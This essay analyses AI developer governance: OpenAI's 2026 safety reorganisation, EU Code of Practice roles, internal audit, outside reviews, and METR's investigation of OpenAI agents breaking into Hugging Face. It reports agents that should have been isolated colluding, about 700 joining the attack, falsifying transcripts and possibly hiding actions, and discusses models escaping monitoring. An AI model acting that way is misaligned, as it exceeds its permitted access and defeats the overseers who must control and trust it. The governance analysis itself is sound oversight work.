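In early July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In a memo quoted by Zeff in Wired, Chen explained that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead (The Next Web, *OpenAI has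 folded safety into research again*, 2026).

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyber. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness Team," and said the research leaders for the different subjects all reported to Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article, and added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

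The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe specialists who divide the work by subject, and OpenAI could still call them the preparedness team even if they no longer work as one. For monitoring, the name matters less than whether anyone combines the specialists' results and has the staff to do it properly. OpenAI's reply establishes that the results can all reach Jain, but not that a team below Jain compares them.

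Chen makes a good argument for working close to research. A biologist who sits with the people training a model may hear about a worrying new source of data before they use it, while someone in a separate department finds out at the next assessment. OpenAI's later work on its Astra model offers some support. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running additional tests, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). That finding obliged OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, so the cyber specialists were evidently still able to reach an inconvenient conclusion.

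But Astra's rating covered only one subject, and dividing the work by subject is most likely to fail where two subjects overlap. Cyber specialists may measure how well a model breaks into other organisations' systems, while loss-of-control specialists measure how often it tries to escape monitoring. If nobody compares the results, the company might not test whether the model can use its hacking skills to disable the monitoring. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of risk, and the warning signs reached several teams that did not combine them.

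That attack is weak evidence about the reorganisation. It happened about two weeks before the reported end of the preparedness team, so the old structure had also failed to combine the warning signs. CTech reports that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that a single team would have prevented the attack.

A developer can combine the two designs by leaving most specialists with the research teams and keeping a small central group outside research. The central group receives the raw results, looks for combinations of risks and repeats the most important tests. This costs more and will annoy the specialists, who will sometimes have to explain their work twice. The extra cost is easy to justify for a company about to release its first model at the Critical level.

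Staff turnover adds to the case for a central group with written records, because new managers can't follow up on a promised repair that only their predecessors remember. Besides Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and a longtime safety researcher, within about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

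### Would OpenAI pass the test?

Glaese would not. A vice president of research and safety is responsible for research, which the Code's list rules out for the monitor.

Jain's case is less clear. If Jain runs only safety work, the ban on running research may not apply, because the Code's wording concerns the monitor's own duties, not the boss's. Jain's rank is a bigger obstacle, because the monitor has to belong to the company's executive management. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. That would put Jain two levels below the chief research officer. The article is a weak source, though its claim fits with Chen having announced the change.

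The purpose of the rule also counts against Jain. The Code's recitals require its measures to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Barring the monitor from running research does little for that aim if a research executive can set the monitor's priorities and judge their performance. OpenAI could reply that every chief risk officer works under a chief executive who is also responsible for research. But a chief executive has to balance research against the company's other interests, including its legal duties, while a chief research officer's main job is to produce better models.

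OpenAI may have given the formal role to someone else. The public version of its governance framework does not name an executive for support and monitoring. The chief compliance officer and the general counsel would not normally run research, and OpenAI Ireland could have appointed its own executive. Appointing any of them might satisfy the ban. They would still need to conduct risk assessments, and if they relied on Jain's staff for that, a research executive would still manage the people doing the monitor's most important work.

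## How can a board get independent assurance that the measures work?

A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, but the directors also need to know how far to trust that report. The officer's staff may have relied on a poor test, or engineers may have stopped running a safeguard that the report still describes. Assurance means checking for such problems and reporting them to the directors. It matters most at a company whose monitor works under a research executive, as OpenAI's may, because the directors have few other checks on what the executives tell them.

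### The Code's test for assurance

To meet the list in Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must make a "relevant party" responsible for telling the supervisory body, or another suitable independent body, whether its risk measures are adequate. This party could be, for example, a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee, and it needs support from an internal audit function or an equivalent and, "as appropriate", from external assurance.

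The list bars the monitor from running research, but it sets no similar limit on the party that gives assurance. On a literal reading, a chief risk officer could do both the monitoring and the assurance, and so report to the board on their own work. That arrangement would probably still fail, because the list also requires internal assurance activities to be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. If a board sub-committee gives the assurance, it needs its own staff or a contract with an outside firm, because directors who have no auditors working for them can only read what the executives send.

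### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test might find that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. An auditor would ask whether the testers chose realistic requests, whether customers get the same safeguard the testers used, and whether anyone would have told the board if the figure had been 60%. A model can do well on every test even if the company's controls are unreliable, and the next model may then do badly without anyone noticing.

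The Code treats external evaluation and the assurance role separately, so hiring an evaluator does not fill that role. In its report on each model, a company must explain to the AI Office how it chose its independent external evaluators, or justify having used none.

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers still consists of tests, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tests models for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research tests whether they scheme against their users, and Irregular tests their hacking skills. Developers also obtain security certificates. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance as a whole or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

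### The case for internal audit

Internal audit here means a separate unit that reports to the board, not just any check a company runs on itself. None of the frontier AI developers seemed to have such a unit when Schuett (2024) argued for one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

Schuett mainly argues that a developer's risk management can fail in ways that nobody notices without looking for them. Staff may never test a model for a certain ability, or may test for it in a laboratory setting that reveals little about real use. The people who build a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result. Most tests measure only behaviour, so a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would pass. Auditors could question how the company picks its tests, compare its choices with other developers', and sit in when staff discuss the results.

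The same auditors could check whether the company follows its safety framework. Pausing development is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Documents alone may not show whether this incentive influenced their judgment, so Schuett also wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff.

Internal audit gives the board a second source of information. Schuett cites Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 as a warning of what can happen when directors distrust what executives tell them, but admits that it is hard to know what an internal audit function would have changed. That caution seems right, because auditors might have documented a skipped safety review but could not have stopped the staff from siding with Altman.

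Internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer may trust an auditor more than they trust a manager, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. Schuett notes that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

### Friction, capture and skill

Audits slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. But he argues that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is only partly convincing, because investors were reacting to visible mistakes and would have no reason to react to a hidden danger until it caused harm.

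Managers can also compromise the auditors' independence. A head of audit may formally report to the board but still depend on executives for a budget, a bonus or the next job. Banks still have this problem after decades of practice. The law firm summary *ECB recommends good practices for banks internal audit functions*, by A&L Goodbody, reports that banks' performance targets for audit heads and their staff often rely too heavily on profit, and that some boards could be more involved in appointing the head of audit and assessing their work. At an AI developer, the board's committee should hire and dismiss the head of audit, and no part of that person's pay should depend on a launch.

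The last limitation Schuett notes is that the benefits depend on the auditors. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so he suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing.

The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025) defines internal audit's primary purpose as helping directors and managers protect the organisation's assets, reputation and sustainability. Systemic risk mostly threatens people outside the company, so an auditor who followed that purpose strictly could rank a likely lawsuit above an unlikely epidemic. The board should therefore state in the audit charter, the document that sets out the auditors' mandate, that harm to the public counts in its own right.

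Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. The main reason for AI developers to have internal audit is that the board needs information that executives have not selected. Even a mediocre audit team would help with this, provided that the directors know its limitations.

### What to audit, and how often

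Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are accurate and safeguards block harmful output | Fast | High | Theft of the model |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in live operation | Moderately | Medium | How often the model's own safeguards fail |
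| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can object, and whether the company keeps its commitments | Slowly | Low | Technical controls that fail despite good procedures |

A governance audit is the cheapest kind of audit because it relies largely on documents and interviews, but it can be badly misleading on its own. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software, and attackers used them.

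A developer with a small audit team should probably start by auditing its systems and governance, because outside evaluators already examine models. Warnings before the Hugging Face attack also got lost between teams inside OpenAI, and better model testing would not have fixed this. The auditors can add model-level work as they recruit specialists, starting with the evaluations the company relies on most for release decisions.

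Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. AI developers change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which means:

365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3 releases a year

Just before the next yearly audit, the latest finding about a safeguard may therefore be three models old. Auditing everything each quarter would fix this, but the interviews and document requests would take up a lot of engineers' time. Safety staff would lose the most time, because they run many of the controls that auditors want to see.

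The board has two cheaper options. Software can continuously check some controls, such as whether logs are complete and who has access to an unreleased model, although someone then has to audit the software. Auditors can also do a rapid review of a single problem in six to eight weeks. That works after a serious incident, but it is far too slow for deciding whether a suspended test may resume, so that decision still needs the chief risk officer's opinion. A sensible mix would be a yearly audit of governance, automatic checks of access and logs, and a rapid review whenever a control fails badly.

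The audit plan also goes out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its models. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An auditor who had set the year's priorities in January would have been relying on an outdated view of the threat. Updating the plan every quarter takes little beyond the head of audit's time.

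### Who carries out the audit, and what they can see

In-house auditors know the company and keep its sensitive information inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Those who come from the safety teams may also have to audit controls they helped design, so they need a waiting period first. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to sensitive information that would otherwise stay inside, and may also want to sell the company consulting services.

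Gomez and colleagues favour having an in-house head of audit who owns the plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. The split between in-house and outside work can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Keeping the head of audit in-house is the right choice for an AI developer, because someone has to follow up on findings after the specialists leave. The company also needs a clear rule about who signs the final opinion, or the head of audit and the specialists may each leave the difficult judgement to the other.

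What auditors can conclude depends on what they see. Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information, which Homewood and colleagues had developed for outside reviews of safety frameworks:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to manage risk.
- Procedural information, such as written procedures and system descriptions, shows whether the design of a control makes sense.
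- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice.
- Technical information, such as logs, test results and the model itself, provides direct evidence of whether a technical control works.

An auditor without the last two can judge the design of a control but not its operation. Auditing standards mark the difference by calling an opinion "reasonable assurance" when the auditor has enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and "limited assurance" when the auditor has done less work or seen less. A board should insist that auditors state in every opinion which kind of assurance they are giving.

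Technical access is also the most dangerous kind to grant, since a thief who copied a model could use it without any safeguards. A company can reduce the danger by having auditors work on its computers in a sealed room, or by limiting how much they see and for how long. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research temporary, restricted access to the private reasoning of two of its models. Many audits need less access than this. To find out who could copy a model, for example, an auditor needs the access records, not the model.

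### One audit, from the plan to the board

Gomez and colleagues provide sample documents for an audit plan and a finding. The case below uses them and invents the steps in between.

The head of audit starts from the company's list of risks. The risk that somebody uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack has one of the highest ratings, and the rating is rising. The auditors trace how such an attack would unfold and mark each point where the company could prevent or contain it. They could examine the test that detects hacking ability, the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the monitoring of users, the response to incidents, and the decision to release the model. The head of audit proposes spending 100 working days on the test in the first quarter, 100 on the filter in the second, and 80 on incident response in the third, and the board approves the plan.

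In the third quarter, the auditors first read the company's incident procedure, which requires staff to act on every severe alert within 30 minutes. They judge the design sound because the procedure names a person for each shift and gives that person the power to cut off a user. They then have to find out whether staff follow the procedure.

They draw 60 severe alerts at random from the monitoring system's own log. Taking a list from the incident team would be easier, but the team might leave out the embarrassing cases. Staff met the deadline in all 60. If they had really been late 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no late response in the sample would be:

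0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%

The auditors can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of responses were late. A sample of 20 would have been much weaker evidence, because it would miss a 5% late rate about 36% of the time. Sampling alerts can't reveal an attack that never set one off, so the auditors also stage a harmless attack without warning the team.

The audit does find a weakness. When the auditors ask for the records of past incidents, they learn that the company deleted some of the conversations on its normal schedule before anyone investigated. Staff had stopped the misuse but could not find out how it began, which makes a repeat more likely. The auditors rate the finding as medium and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. The information security team accepts this, subject to legal advice, and promises the change by the first quarter of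 next year.

The report to the board can be short. It states that staff respond to alerts on time but that the company cannot reliably investigate afterwards. It also gives the evidence for each conclusion and names who must fix the problem and by when. Managers may correct factual errors and add a reply, but they may not change the rating. The following year, the auditors check that the conversations are actually there before they close the finding.

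### Reviews by outsiders

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to assess whether it has kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The review explicitly does not cover whether the outcomes were good. Reviewers can confirm that the right officers approved a risk assessment on time, but the assessment might still be wrong. A board needs at least this kind of review, because there is little point in debating a safeguard that staff never put in place.

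The external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports go further. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning, any claims they dispute, and whether the company was right to remove material from the public version. However, the policy requires a full review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. Outside review therefore becomes compulsory very late. Any earlier review depends largely on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for one.

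The outside review may also reach the board late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the directors may wait 37 days for an outside opinion on a report that the executives have already approved. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the reviews much more useful.

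Anthropic has sought reviews that its policy did not require. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This gives weaker assurance than direct inspection, but it commits the company to specific statements that someone can check later.

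In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, as it had in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and listed the differences between them.

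A reviewer that publicly rejects a company's argument shows some independence, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the criticism. But a weak argument for safety does not prove the danger is high. The directors should ask what missing evidence would settle the question and whether the company can get it before the next model.

Outside reviews vary so much in depth that a board learns little from the word "audited". Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that auditors grade their work on four levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would help a board specify what it is buying. It would be especially useful to the six companies that have agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December, because their accord does not set the depth of the audit. However, companies might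 advertise the lowest level as if it were the highest.

### How an outsider's terms affect independence

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses them. Executives who pick their own reviewer can avoid anyone known to be harsh. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring the Trust to approve the choice. It also excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with such an interest or close personal ties to its staff. The reviewing team's success should also not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Strictly applied, that condition would exclude many specialists, since only a few companies buy this kind of work.

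Payment is harder to solve, because a reviewer who takes a fee may soften a report to keep the client, while one who refuses fees needs donors and may still depend on the company for access. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, so a fee need not ruin a review. Who can end the contract matters more. If the board's committee hires the auditor for several years, an executive who dislikes a report cannot simply choose another auditor.

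A company can also influence a review's conclusion by choosing what evidence the reviewer sees. If it can edit the report too, readers cannot tell whether an omission protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Anthropic lets its reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. A board needs publication less because it can read the full report, but it should make sure the reviewer sends it that report directly.

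### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

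OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to visit for two days. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The two sets overlapped somewhat, so they had about 1,300 transcripts in all. The extra visits greatly improved the investigation, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

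OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

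The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in late July METR had set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. The investigators got only part of what METR had said was needed.

| What METR said an investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased model that made up about 95% |
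| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The public version opens with a statement that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good practice for other reviewers to copy, because readers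 learn of a serious gap even when the reviewer cannot describe it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The team needed the models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

The investigators reported that the model overlooked a large amount of data in one draft and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another case. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no case in which it lied, but could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

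Three investigators who depend on one AI analyst can all make its mistakes, which is the same problem as the shared faulty test. A second model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send the transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

### The critics, and what the investigation could assure

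Critics objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Agents had misbehaved before the period under review and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after it, so the investigation missed much of what a board would want to know. The harshest critics refused to call it independent, because OpenAI controlled the access, could edit the text and could decline to invite the same people again. Official aviation accident investigators, by contrast, do not need the airline's permission.

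The investigators partly concede the last point. They wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that knowing this influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI later chose METR as one of its first four embedded assessors, so METR also had a continuing relationship to protect.

The critics are right about the terms, but the findings are still useful. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They checked their data by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI could not easily have produced an equally credible account alone.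 The numbers are also specific enough for a later investigator to test.

The investigation offers good evidence about what the agents did over about a week, and weaker evidence about why they did it. It gives almost no assurance about OpenAI as a company. None of the seven questions concerned whether staff escalated warnings properly, whether the monitoring was adequate or whether the repairs would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to confirm it, so they did not offer their work as support for the company's account of its response.

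The scale was also small for that purpose. Three people spent six days on site, a total of 18 working days, while the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 80 for the single audit of incident response. An auditor working for OpenAI's board would have needed different records: the June alerts, the messages between teams, and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand these records from management under OpenAI's framework, so it could commission that audit without waiting for the company to invite anyone.

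## What do people in these roles need in order to do their work?

An auditor examining OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack would need time, access to internal messages, and colleagues willing to explain what went wrong. The Code covers such needs in Measure 8.2, which requires the company's management bodies to oversee the resources each role-holder gets, and Measure 8.3, which requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture.

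### Staff, money, information and computing power

Samwald and colleagues list four resources in Measure 8.2: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The amounts must be "appropriate for the systemic risks", with no minimum for any of them. A reasonable allocation might look like this:

| Role | Staff | Money | Information | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
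| Oversight | An analyst who works for the committee | A budget for outside advice | Raw test results and a list of overdue fixes | None of its own, but a view of how the company divides it |
| Ownership | Engineers who can drop other work for a repair | Enough to absorb a delayed launch | Alerts from every team | Capacity for safeguards and retests |
| Support and monitoring | People who can design and run tests | Pay that matches the research division's | The same access to models as researchers | A reserved share for its own tests and monitors |
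| Assurance | Auditors and AI specialists | A budget that executives cannot cut | Logs, records and interviews | A little, to repeat a sample of tests |

Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures described a shortage of staff to Reuters. According to The Decoder, they said that the company often runs many model evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Suppose that tests produce 10,000 records of agents' activity a week and that each of four reviewers can read 50 a day. In a five-day week they would read:

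4 × 50 × 5 = 1,000 records, or 10%

The monitor could still write a weekly report, but the report would cover only a tenth of what happened. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the share only to 20%, so a developer has to let AI models do most of the reading. The shortage is then of computing power instead of staff, because the monitoring models run on the same chips that researchers want for training. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI said after the attack that it would give more computing power to monitoring its models' written reasoning.

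The same Reuters sources said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Extra staff cannot make up for this lack of information. If nobody records what a model does during a test, the owner doesn't know when to stop it, the chief risk officer has nothing to challenge, and the auditor has nothing to sample.

Specialists can also leave faster than a company replaces them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do anything a human can. This is one critic's count, and it depends on whose work he included. But a monitor who loses half of a team that small will probably have to stop some kinds of testing.

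Money is probably the least scarce of the four at the largest developers. As with auditors' contracts, it matters more who controls it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over the next four years. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

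The promise was hard to enforce because it was vague. It could have meant 20% in every year or 5% a year for four years. It was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company's total was growing quickly. If that total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by 2026.

The wording then changed. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), American senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% to safety efforts across the whole company. "Safety efforts" may include filters and monitoring that a product needs anyway, so OpenAI could keep the new promise without giving long-term research any more computing resources.

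A chief risk officer could easily end up in the same position as the Superalignment team, although that team did research and did not hold one of the Code's four roles. An officer who has to ask the research division for chips can repeat a test only when the division can spare them, which is least likely just before a launch. The company should reserve a fixed number of chip-hours per month for the officer, and the board's risk committee should see how many the officer asked for, received and used.

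### Signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires companies to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk are independent enough to be unbiased.
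- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risk, or give it to the authorities, with reasonable grounds to believe it.

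A company can send a yearly email about its whistleblower policy in an afternoon, so the email is weak evidence that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. A survey is more informative, but its average can hide the answers that matter most. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom assess systemic risk. If 90% of the others feel comfortable raising concerns but only half of the 40 do, the company-wide result is still 89%. The board should ask for the risk staff's answers separately, and an outside firm should collect them, because in a group of 40 a manager might guess who wrote what.

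The number of reports is as hard to interpret as the number of a risk officer's appeals. The board learns more by following a few reports to the end and checking who answered, how quickly, and what changed.

A channel to the board is of little use if staff are penalised for using it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says its human resources staff gave him an official warning after he shared a memo about security with the board. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the interview in which he said this. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Even so, other employees would take such a warning to mean that they need permission to inform the directors.

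### Shares and launch dates

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Staff at AI developers have such incentives too, because much of their pay is in shares.

Suppose that a researcher holds shares worth $2 million, and that launching a model on time would raise their price by 5% compared with launching late. The punctual launch is worth $100,000 to the researcher. If it also carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, the researcher's expected loss is:

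$2,000,000 × 0.001 = $2,000

The gain is 50 times the expected loss, and the harm to people outside the company does not enter into the calculation. Staff who must hold shares for years want the company to avoid scandals that are likely to come out, but this gives much less protection against a rare catastrophe.

EU banking rules require banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own job, regardless of how the business they control performs. An AI developer could do the same by paying its risk officers and auditors in cash over several years instead of giving them shares of similar value. This would be expensive when share prices are rising, and some candidates would refuse it.

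Shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Sherwood News reports the open letter group's claim that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit documents that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, and dropped the clause.

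A launch date can put pressure on staff even if nobody gets a bonus for meeting it. In 2024 OpenAI cut safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to meet a May launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, so a tester who needed more time would have had to ask colleagues to cancel the party as well as the launch. One person told the Washington Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners, although another representative conceded that this was not the best way to do it. A week is about a quarter of the time that the Code now treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

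### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say they feared nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) bases this account on messages its reporters saw. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures afterwards.

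OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story, Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it had to improve faster. He did not dispute in this reply that the emails exist.

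The executives did answer the warning, so "overruled" might be more accurate than the headline's "ignored". Overruling a warning can be legitimate, since safety staff will sometimes ask for precautions that aren't worthwhile. Their answer was poor because it addressed the schedule but, as far as the published account shows, not the risk. An owner who rejects such a warning should explain in writing why the existing monitoring is good enough. A copy should go to the chief risk officer, who can then appeal to the board's committee.

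Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI continued the tests despite the later warning signs Sabin describes. But if the company had already agreed to monitor its tests more closely, it would at least have had people whose job was to take those signs seriously.

In comments quoted by Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, objected to a company blog post that seemed to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on a concern. OpenAI's new rule for pausing tests reverses this burden of proof for the most severe automatic alerts. The company could extend the rule to warnings from people by requiring the owner either to answer any written warning about a safety control within a week or to pause the activity in question.

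### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it dismissed the three over a "breach of trust" and that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

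The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and with posts on X. Their accounts of what the company told them differ:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say they heard | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI gave no details and nothing in writing |
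| Balesni | Safety research, including the investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Programme manager in safety | Opening an executive's email | The access came from recruiting work, and the IT department did not remove it when asked |

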